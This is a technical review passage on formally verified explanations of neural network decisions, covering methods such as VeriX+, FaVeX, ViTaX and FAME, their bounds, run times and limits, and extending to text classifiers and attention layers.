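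Solvers can discard most combinations in bulk, but the problem is NP-hard, and running time grows steeply in practice. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measured this growth on networks with 16 neurons per layer. Explaining the test instances of the Australian credit data with the 2019 method took 32 seconds for two hidden layers, 150 seconds for three and 6,156 seconds for four. Explaining an image of 784 pixels also requires 784 solver queries, one for each pixel.

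### Speeding up the exact computation

One remedy is to answer the easy questions without the solver. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first compute a range for each neuron by interval arithmetic. In their example, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = \max(x_1 + x_2,\ 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1 - x_2,\ 0),$$

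and the scores of the two classes are $A = h_1 + h_2$ and $B = h_1 - h_2$. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the class is $A$.

1. To test whether $x_2$ can go, the program keeps $x_1 = 0.7$ and lets $x_2$ vary. Then $h_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. Score $A$ is at least 1.1 and score $B$ at most 1.0, so $A$ always wins. The program frees $x_2$ without calling the solver.
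2. To test $x_1$, it keeps $x_2 = 0.2$. Now the bounds only show that $A$ is at least 0.2 and $B$ at most 0.9, which settles nothing. The solver finds that at $x_1 = 0$ both scores are 0.2, so $A$ no longer wins and $x_1$ has to stay.

The bounds in the second step are loose because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. Score $B$ could reach 0.9 only if $h_1$ were at its highest while $h_2$ was at its lowest, but both rise with $x_1$, and the true maximum is 0.4. The computed range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every value the neuron can take and possibly others. A proof based on it is therefore valid, but if the proof fails, the property may still hold.

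Even inconclusive bounds are useful, because if they show that a neuron's sum cannot change sign, the solver has one fewer case distinction to consider. In the tests on handwritten digits, this removed between 52% and 68% of the distinctions. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons and images of 64 pixels, the time for 180 explanations fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds. With 784 pixels and six layers of eight neurons, the time for 20 explanations fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. On a smaller network with four layers of eight neurons, however, the new method increased the time from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds.

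Queiroz and colleagues reduce the number of open cases differently, by cutting a feature's range in half and running the solver on each half separately. Suppose a neuron computes $-x_1 + 2x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0.2 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.5. The sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so its sign is open. In the half where $x_2$ is at least 0.35, the sum is never negative and the neuron is linear. A feature can be dropped only if the solver finds no counterexample in either half.

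Slicing up to three features this way cut the time on the four-layer networks by 40% for the heart disease data and 37% for the Australian credit data. On a hepatitis dataset it increased the time by 35%, and on two-layer networks it never helped. The features to slice were chosen at random, so a better choice might save more time.

A third attempt, *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability* (Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha, 2025), replaced the logical implications that describe each neuron in the 2019 encoding with plain inequalities, which saves one variable and one constraint per neuron. The constraints were up to 18% faster to build, but computing the explanations took about as long as before.

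Such explanations have improved somewhat since 2019, so Marques-Silva's verdict of no observable improvement is a little harsh. The first networks explained had one hidden layer and distinguished two digits, whereas Gomes and colleagues explain networks that have several layers and distinguish ten digits, in about two minutes per image. But these methods reduce the computing time by a factor of ten at best, and in Queiroz's tests a single extra layer multiplied it by 41. Speed-ups of this size will not make exact explanations feasible for networks with thousands of neurons.

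### Restricting the distance

A *distance-restricted explanation* has to guarantee the class only for inputs within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the instance. The condition from the original definition gains one clause:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big(\lVert x - v \rVert \leq \varepsilon \ \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

The explanation must again be minimal. Distance is usually the largest change in any single feature. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every free pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.1 at the same time.

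The formula above connects explanations to the much larger field of adversarial robustness. An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from a correctly classified one but gets a different class. A network is locally robust at an input if no adversarial example exists within distance $\varepsilon$. The formula is equivalent to local robustness when $X$ is empty, and otherwise rules out only the adversarial examples within that distance that leave the features in $X$ unchanged.

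Each step of the deletion algorithm is therefore a robustness question that researchers can give to any neural network verifier. These verifiers are improving quickly, and a yearly competition compares them. Marques-Silva concludes that computing a distance-restricted explanation is as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor that depends on the number of features.

The questions are still NP-hard in general, but a small neighbourhood makes them easier. If the inputs can change only a little, the sum inside each neuron can also change only a little. Most of these sums then stay on one side of zero, so only a few neurons have to be split into separate cases.

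### What the distance does to the meaning

Consider a classifier with two features between 0 and 1 that returns class 1 if

$$3x_1 + x_2 - 2 > 0.$$

At the input (1, 1), the left side is 2, so the class is 1. Over the whole feature space, the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 keeps the left side at 1 or more for any $x_2$, but if only $x_2$ is fixed at 1, the left side falls to −1 when $x_1$ is 0.

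Now let the distance be 0.4. The worst input in the neighbourhood is (0.6, 0.6), where the left side is 1.8 + 0.6 − 2 = 0.4. The class cannot change even if both features are free, so the explanation is the empty set.

With a general distance $\varepsilon$, the left side can fall to $2 - 4\varepsilon$ if both features are free, to $2 - 3\varepsilon$ if only $x_1$ is free, and to $2 - \varepsilon$ if only $x_2$ is free. This gives three different answers for the same decision:

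| Distance $\varepsilon$ | Explanations of the decision at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | the empty set |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.667 | $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ |
| From 0.667 up to 1 (the whole space) | $\{x_1\}$ |

So $x_2$ is irrelevant at small distances, relevant at medium ones and irrelevant again over the whole space. At a distance of 0.6, fixing $x_2$ is sufficient only because $x_1$ cannot fall below 0.4, and once $x_1$ can fall further, fixing $x_2$ no longer guarantees the decision. Anyone asking whether a feature such as gender played a part in a decision would therefore have to specify a distance.

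An empty explanation means that no change within the chosen distance can alter the class, but a user could easily misread it as meaning that the decision does not depend on the features. The length of an explanation is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how robust the network is. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared two networks that recognise traffic signs. Explanations for the 20-neuron network contained 352 features on average at a distance of 0.05, while those for the 100-neuron network contained only 287 at twice that distance. They attributed the difference to the larger network's greater robustness.

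On images, a small $\varepsilon$ stands for noise that a person would hardly notice, but on a loan application it is less clear what $\varepsilon$ should be, or how many years of age should count as much as a thousand dollars of income. If Bessie's application is further than $\varepsilon$ from Clive's, the guarantee attached to his refusal does not cover her. He could again get a formally correct explanation that fits her approval just as well.

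### Fewer questions for the verifier

Wu, Wu and Barrett introduced VeriX in 2023. It computes distance-restricted explanations of image classifiers by sending a verifier one robustness query per pixel. It tries to free the pixels in order, from the least to the most influential on the prediction. Its successor, VeriX+, uses a different estimate of a pixel's influence, based on a lower bound on the score of the predicted class when only that pixel varies.

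The order in which features are tested strongly affects the length of the explanation. De Palma and colleagues compared three orders on the 20-neuron traffic sign network. Explanations averaged 737 features with VeriX's order, 357 with VeriX+'s, and 352 with their own, which is based on the predicted class's lead over its closest rival instead of its score alone.

VeriX+ also reduces the number of queries by testing whether a whole batch of pixels can be free. If the batch passes, one query has settled all of its pixels. If it fails, VeriX+ splits the batch in half and tests each half, as in a binary search. This works well when the explanation is short, because most batches then pass. When many pixels have to stay, most batches fail, and the search has to test single pixels anyway, after wasting queries on the batches.

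VeriX+ can instead use QuickXplain, an older algorithm for finding minimal sets. QuickXplain splits the features into two halves, fixes the first half and finds which features in the second are still necessary. It then fixes only those and finds which features in the first half are necessary. It searches each half by splitting it again in the same way. If a half contains no necessary features, the algorithm drops it after a single check.

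In 2025, Bassan and colleagues used abstraction refinement to make the questions smaller. Their method merges neurons that behave alike and widens the output range to cover the resulting error. A set of features that provably guarantees the class in the smaller network also does so in the original. The reverse need not hold, so a feature that seems necessary in the smaller network may be unnecessary in the original. To address this, the method restores neurons step by step and tries again to shorten the explanation.

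### Reusing the answers

Each question in the deletion algorithm is nearly identical to the previous one, because it adds only one or a few features to those already free. FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, uses this similarity in two ways.

The first concerns the proofs, which are produced by a branch-and-bound verifier. The verifier computes bounds on the scores, and if these are inconclusive, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into one branch where the neuron's sum is negative and another where it is not. It continues until it has settled every branch, found a counterexample or run out of time. FaVeX stores the splits and starts the next question from them, so the verifier doesn't have to find them again.

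The second concerns the counterexamples. Before attempting a proof, verifiers usually run an attack, which changes the input step by step to lower the predicted class's lead. FaVeX starts from the point where the previous attack came closest to success and varies only the newly freed features, running 128 such searches in parallel. This accounted for most of the time saved in most of the tests on small networks.

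Like VeriX+, FaVeX begins with batches, but it switches to single features as soon as a batch of one fails. The table shows the average time per image in seconds. "One by one" is the strategy of VeriX and "batches" is that of VeriX+. De Palma and colleagues reran both with their own verifier and feature order.

| Neurons | Images | Distance | Features in explanation | One by one | Batches | FaVeX |
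|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | Traffic signs | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| about 25,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 255 | 1,165 | 1,027 | 613 |
| about 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 457 | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 |

The last two rows are for a looser kind of explanation, and the last row is an average over only three images. On the largest network, processing pixels in batches was slower than processing them one by one, because more than half of the 784 pixels had to stay in the explanation. Reusing the splits didn't help on the two large networks either. De Palma and colleagues suspect that with so many neurons, a split that was useful for one question is unlikely to be useful for the next.

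Explaining the largest network's prediction for a single image still takes more than an hour, and this network is a favourable case. Its designers trained it to be provably robust on digits up to a distance of 0.2, which amounts to training it to have empty explanations at that distance. The images are also tiny. The computation is slow partly because it has to free features one at a time or in small batches. FAME, a method from 2026, is designed to free many pixels at once.

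### When the verifier runs out of time

On large networks, the verifier often reaches its time limit without finding a proof or a counterexample. The algorithm then usually keeps the feature in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may no longer be minimal. With a limit of 60 seconds per question, De Palma and colleagues spent about four hours per digit on the largest network and ended up with 452 pixels. The verifier had not found a counterexample for any of them, so nobody could tell which pixels mattered and which were kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

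They therefore propose *verifier-optimal* explanations, which divide the features into three groups:

1. *Invariants* are features that the verifier has proved can all vary together within the distance without changing the class.
2. *Unknowns* are features on which the verifier ran out of time. FaVeX lets them vary in all later questions.
3. *Counterfactuals* are features for which the verifier found a change of class, in an input where the invariants and unknowns could vary too.

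The explanation consists of the unknowns and the counterfactuals. Letting the unknowns vary gives the attack more pixels to change, so it succeeds more often and the verifier wastes less time. On the largest network, the time per digit fell from about four hours to 74 minutes. The explanations were about 1% larger, at 457 pixels, but they now included 207 counterfactuals. In one example, the counterfactuals marked the strokes that would turn the digit into another.

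The new definition is less rigorous. In a worked example with nine features, the ordinary procedure proves that the eighth feature can vary, but the new procedure lists it as a counterfactual because the class can change once an unknown feature varies as well. The explanation as a whole may therefore not need every counterfactual feature.

None of the 207 pixels can be dropped, because the verifier found a counterexample for each. They are a complete distance-restricted explanation by themselves if the class cannot change while all the other pixels vary within the allowed distance. The verifier ran out of time before determining whether it can, so the 207 pixels may not be sufficient.

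### Asking about one dangerous class

All these methods treat every change of class alike. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, object that some mistakes are far worse than others. In their example, a network recognises a stop sign but would most easily switch to "No Passing", which they consider a low-risk mistake. The dangerous mistake would be to read the sign as a 60 km/h speed limit. An ordinary distance-restricted explanation has to rule out both, so it includes pixels that matter only for the low-risk mistake.

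Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class $t$. It ranks the features by how strongly they affect a switch from the actual class $y$ to $t$, with the most sensitive first. It then looks for the longest initial stretch $A$ of this ranking whose features can all vary by $\varepsilon$ without letting $t$ catch up. In terms of the bounds on the two scores, the condition is

$$l_{y,A} > u_{t,A},$$

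where $l_{y,A}$ is the lowest score that $y$ can have while the features in $A$ vary, and $u_{t,A}$ is the highest score that $t$ can have.

A binary search finds the stretch. With 16 features, the program might find, in order, that 16 are too many, eight are too many, four are safe, six are too many and five are safe, so the stretch is the first five features. For an image with 784 pixels, the search takes about ten checks instead of 784.

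ViTaX returns features that may change, the reverse of an abductive explanation, which returns features to hold fixed. Wang and colleagues call the result a semifactual, meaning that even if these sensitive features change by $\varepsilon$, the network will not prefer the dangerous class. The features outside $A$ form a weak distance-restricted explanation against $t$, but it may be much longer than necessary because the search stops at the first feature that breaks the guarantee and never tests whether later ones could vary.

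Wang and colleagues also say the guarantee shows that the original classification persists, but their condition does not prove this. The condition compares $y$ only with $t$, so a third class could still score higher than both. The network could classify the stop sign as "No Passing" without violating the guarantee, and a car that relied on the network would then fail to stop. To rule this out, the verifier would also have to check every other class, at least for the features in $A$.

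## FAME: freeing many pixels at once by over-approximation

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriX+, which tests pixels from the least to the most influential. This order strongly affects how long the explanations are. But choosing a good order requires some knowledge of which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show.

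*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove this dependence. Its algorithm, Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation, comes from Airbus, the French research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It uses an over-approximation of the network to estimate the effect of every pixel at once, then frees a large group in one step. The pixels it frees are therefore provably free, but it may keep others that it could have freed.

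### Why parallel tests are not enough

The deletion algorithm has to test pixels one after another, because each test must also let the pixels already freed vary. If it tested all 784 pixels of a digit at the same time, each on its own, and freed every pixel that passed, the result would often be wrong, because two pixels that can't change the class separately may still change it together.

Fixing pixels in parallel is safe, though. Suppose some pixels are already free, and an attack changes the class by varying them and one more pixel. That extra pixel must stay fixed as long as the others are free, whether the remaining pixels are fixed or freed. A program can therefore run hundreds of attacks at once and fix every pixel for which one succeeds.

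Freeing a group of pixels requires information about how their effects add up, which a verifier's yes-or-no answer does not provide. Boumazouza and colleagues get this information from the bounds that verifiers compute to produce that answer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) also extracts such bounds, to explain networks that add up the outputs of smaller networks.

### Linear bounds

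Interval arithmetic discards information about how the neurons depend on each other. Linear bounds keep some of it by enclosing each neuron's value between two linear functions of the input pixels.

Weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need approximating. Suppose a neuron's sum $t$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Its output, $\max(t, 0)$, is flat up to $t = 0$ and then rises. The straight line $t/2 + 1/2$ is an upper bound that matches the output at both ends of the range but is too high by 0.5 at $t = 0$. The program can use the constant 0 as a lower bound. It replaces every ReLU whose input could be negative or positive with such bounds, then substitutes layer by layer to get a linear formula for the whole network.

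The small network from the interval arithmetic example shows the advantage of a linear formula. Its two scores were $A = h_1 + h_2$ and $B = h_1 - h_2$. With $x_2$ fixed, the intervals allowed $B$ to exceed $A$ by up to 0.7. A linear formula preserves the cancellation of $h_1$ in $B - A$, which leaves $-2h_2$. Since $h_2$ is never negative, $B$ can at most equal $A$.

For a classifier, let $f_c$ be the score of the predicted class $c$ and $f_i$ that of a rival $i$. The method gives, for every input $x'$ in the neighbourhood,

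$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \ \leq\ W^i \cdot x' + w^i .$$

$W^i$ contains one slope per pixel, and $w^i$ is a constant. If the right-hand side is below zero, the rival cannot win. Researchers call this family of methods linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis. FAME uses one of these methods, CROWN, which also underlies the leading verifiers.

### The batch certificate

Two quantities follow from the formula. The first is its value at the image itself, $b_i = W^i \cdot x + w^i$, which Boumazouza and colleagues call the worst-case margin. The other is the most that pixel $j$ can add when it varies, written $c_{ij}$. If every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, this is $\varepsilon$ times the size of the pixel's slope. FAME may free a set of pixels $A$ if

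$$\Phi(A) \ =\ \max_{i \neq c}\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}\Big) \ \leq\ 0 .$$

Suppose there is one rival class, the margin is −1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. One pixel has a slope of 6 and can add 0.6. Another has a slope of −7 and can add 0.7 by getting darker.

- If FAME frees only the first pixel, the total is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the class is safe.
- If it frees only the second, the total is −0.3, which is also safe.
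- If it frees both, the total is 0.3, and the certificate fails.

Separate tests would have passed both pixels. The certificate adds up their effects before it allows either. As with interval bounds, a failed certificate does not prove that the class can change. (Strictly, the total should be below zero, since a total of exactly zero allows a tie.)

If the certificate holds for all pixels together, the explanation is empty. If $b_i$ is positive for some rival, the formula cannot confirm the class of even the unchanged image, so FAME can free no pixels. This can happen even when the network classifies the image confidently, because one linear formula has to cover the whole neighbourhood and may be far too high at its centre.

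### Packing as many pixels as possible

FAME looks for the largest set that passes. Each rival class has a budget of $-b_i$, and each freed pixel uses up $c_{ij}$ of it. With $y_j = 1$ if pixel $j$ goes free and 0 otherwise, the task is

$$\max \sum_j y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j c_{ij}\, y_j \leq -b_i \ \text{ for every rival } i .$$

This is a knapsack problem, the task of packing as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. With a single rival class it is easy, since FAME can free the pixels with the smallest weights first until it reaches the limit. With several rival classes, a pixel with a small weight against one class may have a large weight against another, and the problem becomes NP-hard.

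FAME therefore uses a shortcut. For each pixel it computes the share of each budget that the pixel would use, notes the largest share, and takes the pixel for which this is smallest. In an example by Boumazouza and colleagues, the budgets against classes 1 and 2 are 10 and 20:

| Pixel | Cost against class 1 | Cost against class 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
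| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The program frees pixel 3 and then pixel 1, which together use 5 of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing pixel 2 too would raise the first total to 12, so the program keeps it fixed. In a single round on real networks, the shortcut was about nine to thirteen times faster than an exact MILP solver, and its explanations were at most about nine pixels longer.

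### Tighter bounds on smaller domains

Bounds get looser as more pixels vary, because more neurons can then switch between their two cases. Bounds for the full neighbourhood have to allow for all 784 pixels changing together, even if FAME will free only 300 of them. Earlier methods avoided this by letting only the first pixels in their order vary. Boumazouza and colleagues instead limit the number of pixels that vary, without specifying which:

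$$\Omega^m(x) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \leq m\}.$$

The first condition limits how much each pixel changes, and the second lets at most $m$ pixels change. If a set of no more than $m$ pixels passes the certificate on this domain, FAME can free it, because every input that varies only those pixels lies inside the domain. Increasing $m$ allows a larger set but loosens the bounds, so FAME tries every value of $m$ and keeps the largest set it finds.

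Then it repeats the process until a round frees no more pixels. To free 350 pixels in one step, the bounds would have to cover every possible choice of 350. Once FAME has freed 300, the bounds only have to cover those 300 together with every choice of 50 others. This domain is smaller, so the new bounds are often tight enough to free pixels that FAME couldn't free before.

Each round has to count the pixels freed in earlier rounds again, using their new contributions. The published pseudocode instead starts each round's sum from an empty set. In the example with contributions of 0.6 and 0.7, a program that followed it literally would free one pixel in the first round and the other in the second, although together they exceed the margin. Applying the certificate again to the complete set of freed pixels would catch the error.

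Finally, FAME tests the remaining pixels individually, still with CROWN bounds. The result is an *abstract minimal explanation*, from which no further pixel can be removed using these bounds. This last step again requires an order for testing pixels, but only for those left after the rounds.

### How far the result is from minimal

An abstract minimal explanation guarantees the class, but it may contain pixels that an exact solver could free. Boumazouza and colleagues define its distance from minimality as the number of extra pixels it has compared with the closest truly minimal explanation inside it.

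To estimate the distance, FAME adds an exact phase. It first attacks each remaining pixel while letting the freed pixels vary too. If an attack succeeds, the pixel has to stay. The number of pixels for which no attack succeeds is an upper bound on the distance. VeriX+ then tests these pixels with Marabou, an exact verifier.

| Network | Pixels in doubt | Pixels the exact phase removed |
|---|---|---|
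| Digits, fully connected | 44.2 | 0.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 219.6 | 0.0 |

The paper reports the number of pixels in doubt as FAME's distance from minimality, which probably makes FAME look worse than it is. The exact phase could remove fewer than nine pixels on average, even where more than 200 were in doubt. However, VeriX+ also keeps a pixel when its solver, Marabou, returns no answer, so these small numbers prove that FAME came close to minimality only if Marabou answered nearly every query.

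### Sizes and run times against VeriX+

Wu and colleagues trained the four networks. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 on the digits and 0.01 on the traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages come from 100 images per dataset, excluding those with empty explanations. All runs used a laptop-class Apple processor. The table gives the average explanation size in pixels and the time in seconds.

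| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, all rounds | FAME plus exact phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 448 in 0.4 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 190 in 0.5 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 243 in 1.0 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 379 in 1.4 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

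On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME without the exact phase was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and gave a shorter explanation. VeriX+ found a different minimal explanation that happened to be longer.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but on the fully connected traffic-sign network FAME's explanations are 6% longer than those of VeriX+. For the same network, one round leaves 243 pixels and all rounds leave 333, although further rounds should only free more pixels. The paper does not explain this.

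The VeriX+ baseline is also questionable. For the same networks and allowed changes, Wu and colleagues report average VeriX+ explanations of 179.5 pixels on the fully connected digit network and 100.8 on the convolutional one. Both are shorter than anything FAME achieved. The two teams may have averaged over different images, but whether FAME's explanations are shorter on the digits depends on which team's VeriX+ figures one accepts. FAME's speed advantage is better supported, since Boumazouza and colleagues timed both methods on the same machine.

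Batch freeing helped far more on an industrial model. *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) reports preliminary results for an Airbus network that predicts stress in an aircraft structure from 216 loads. An exact solver alone took almost 19 minutes per explanation. Running batch freeing first cut the time to 2.1 seconds, because a single bound computation freed 176 of the 216 inputs on average. The explanations also shrank from 107 inputs to 36. On images of digits, the same approach freed 286 of 784 pixels at once and cut the time from 3,877 to 496 seconds.

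### A residual network on colour photographs

The largest test used ResNet-2B, a small network with residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The network sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Each colour value could change by up to 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network, while FAME, running on a data-centre GPU, finished on every image it processed.

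Here the bounds were so loose that a single round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds, which recompute the bounds on smaller domains, raised this to 476 but took 32 minutes per image.

For the complete procedure, however, Boumazouza and colleagues report only 241 freed pixels, which leaves an explanation of about 783 pixels, or three quarters of the photograph. The last step tests pixels that are still fixed, so it should not lower the number of free ones. Boumazouza and colleagues mention "final safety checks" at this step but don't explain what they do. The number could have dropped because these checks withdrew wrongly freed pixels, or because it is an average over different images.

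They call these the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. Wu and colleagues had already explained convolutional networks on the same photographs, and a small transformer that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. Judging by its layer sizes, ResNet-2B has about 6,000 neurons, far fewer than the 230,000 in the robustly trained digit network that De Palma and colleagues explained.

### What verifiers would have to deliver

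The four networks in the main experiments have about 3,000 to 31,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), and ResNet-2B has about 110,000. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million. Large language models have hundreds of billions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale to these models.

Verifiers themselves can handle larger networks than this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists VGG-16 among the test problems, along with residual networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. But some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, whereas FAME needs useful bounds when hundreds of pixels vary together. Another set of problems uses two vision transformers, a more recent type of image classifier. They have at most 76,000 parameters because the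 team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow to make verification easier.

Results from the same competition suggest how much is lost by relying on linear bounds alone. One entrant, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and then computed linear bounds, without splitting problems into cases. It proved 544 properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, which ran without a GPU and faced several sets of problems whose designers had removed the cases that simple bounds can prove. However, SuperSimple also used α-CROWN, an optimised version of the bounds that FAME does not yet have. Boumazouza and colleagues expect direct improvements from adding it.

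Splitting the problem into smaller regions, as branch-and-bound verifiers do, would help more, because the straight lines fit the network more closely there. A GPU can process tens of thousands of regions at once, according to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). In FAME, each region would have its own slopes and budgets, and a set of pixels would have to fit within every region's budgets, so the knapsack problem would grow with the number of regions.

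The remaining pixels still need exact answers. For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, it left 5% unanswered overall and 14% on the worst network. Explaining a 32-by-32 image can require a thousand questions, so a 5% failure rate would leave about 50 pixels undecided. The rate would probably be higher, because an explanation algorithm frees as many pixels as it can, so many of its questions involve cases in which the class is close to changing.

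The software may improve quickly. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the competition. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, only 56 fewer than the winner. But it mostly combines known techniques, which already struggle with networks much smaller than those in everyday use.

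## Language models: explaining decisions about text

Distance-restricted explanations suit images because a pixel can change slightly in brightness. Words do not change by degrees, so anyone giving a guarantee about a text classifier must first specify which word replacements it covers. Large language models produce sampled text instead of a class, which adds another difficulty.

### Letting words vary

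*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny et al., 2021) computes provably correct explanations for sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a film review or a tweet is positive or negative. The classifiers are neural networks that represent each word by an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar words. The paper uses five numbers per word, so a 50-word text becomes 250 numbers, which a verifier can let vary as it would the pixels of an image.

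Researchers have tried two kinds of region around a word's embedding, a ball of radius ε and the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the $k$ closest words. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the two closest words to "dull" at (0.2, 0.1) were "boring" at (0.1, 0.3) and "slow" at (0.4, 0.2). The box for "dull" would run from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first dimension and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. It would contain both replacements, but also points such as (0.4, 0.3) that match no word. A proof that covers the whole box therefore holds for the real words in it, but an explanation may have to include a word because of a counterexample that no text could produce.

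A set of words guarantees the verdict if the verdict stays the same however the other words change within their regions, as in a distance-restricted explanation. La Malfa and colleagues looked for the set with the lowest total weight, where the user assigns each word a weight. With equal weights, this is the set with the fewest words. Without the regions, the explanation would usually be useless. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the explanation contains every word even when each region is a ball of radius 0.1.

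One algorithm, based on hitting sets, computes the smallest set of words that includes at least one word changed in each counterexample found so far. A verifier then tests the set. If the verifier finds a new counterexample, the algorithm adds it to the list and computes a new set. If the verifier finds none, the set is an explanation, and no smaller one exists.

The hitting-set method converges slowly when counterexamples change many words at once, because almost any set of words then hits them. La Malfa and colleagues so added attacks that change as few words as possible. Their other algorithm uses branch and bound to search directly for the largest set of words that can all vary. For the review "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", the plain hitting-set method took 115 seconds, the version with attacks took 10 seconds, and branch and bound took 0.4 seconds. For one misspelled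 tweet, the plain method failed to finish in two hours, while the version with attacks took 159 seconds and branch and bound took 931.

The networks had three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters. La Malfa and colleagues explained 40 texts from each of three datasets, with lengths from 10 to 100 words. The running time depended heavily on the size of the regions. Branch and bound took about 8 seconds per text with balls of radius 0.01 and about 2,540 seconds with balls of radius 0.1, where the spread in times was as large as 2,540 seconds.

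### What these explanations revealed

The classifier called the "not nearly as dreadful" review negative, and the explanation showed that the classifier relied on the word "not" without recognising the double negation. La Malfa and colleagues also used the method to look for bias by searching for explanations that excluded certain words, such as the names of actors and directors. If no explanation exists without those words, changing them alone can change the classification. This happened with a review that mentions Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor. However, the regions in that test covered the 375 nearest words, and regions that wide contain many points that don't correspond to any name.

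La Malfa and colleagues also tested Anchors, the sampling-based tool, on film reviews. For fully connected networks, its explanations kept the verdict in 99.6% of Anchors' own samples, but only 12.5% of the explanations held throughout the boxes. For convolutional networks, none did. Ignatiev and colleagues had found the same problem on tabular data. On text, however, some of the counterexamples lie between word embeddings and match no actual word, and La Malfa and colleagues did not report how many of the failures an actual sentence could cause.

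Another reservation is that La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the sentiment task itself, which places words that signal the same sentiment close together. A word's nearest neighbours are then mostly words the network already treats alike. This makes short explanations easier to prove, but a guarantee that covers replacing "dull" with "boring" or "slow" doesn't cover replacing it with "brilliant".

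### Attention layers

Modern language models are transformers, which use attention layers to combine information from different words. For each word, the layer computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, each a list of numbers. It multiplies the query of one word with the key of another, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which uses exponentials and division. Finally, it uses these weights to average the values.

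A neuron in the networks of the previous sections multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, whereas attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the text. A sentence of 20 words produces 400 scores in each attention unit (or *head*), and each score is a sum of many products of two unknown quantities.

Verifiers enclose each product between flat planes. Suppose a query number $q$ and a key number $k$ can each lie between −1 and 1. Two planes are valid upper bounds on their product:

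$$qk \leq q - k + 1, \qquad qk \leq k - q + 1.$$

At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the product is −1, the left-hand bound gives 3, and the right-hand bound gives exactly −1. At $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, the two bounds swap values. Using both planes everywhere would be more precise, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially as the bounds pass through the network.

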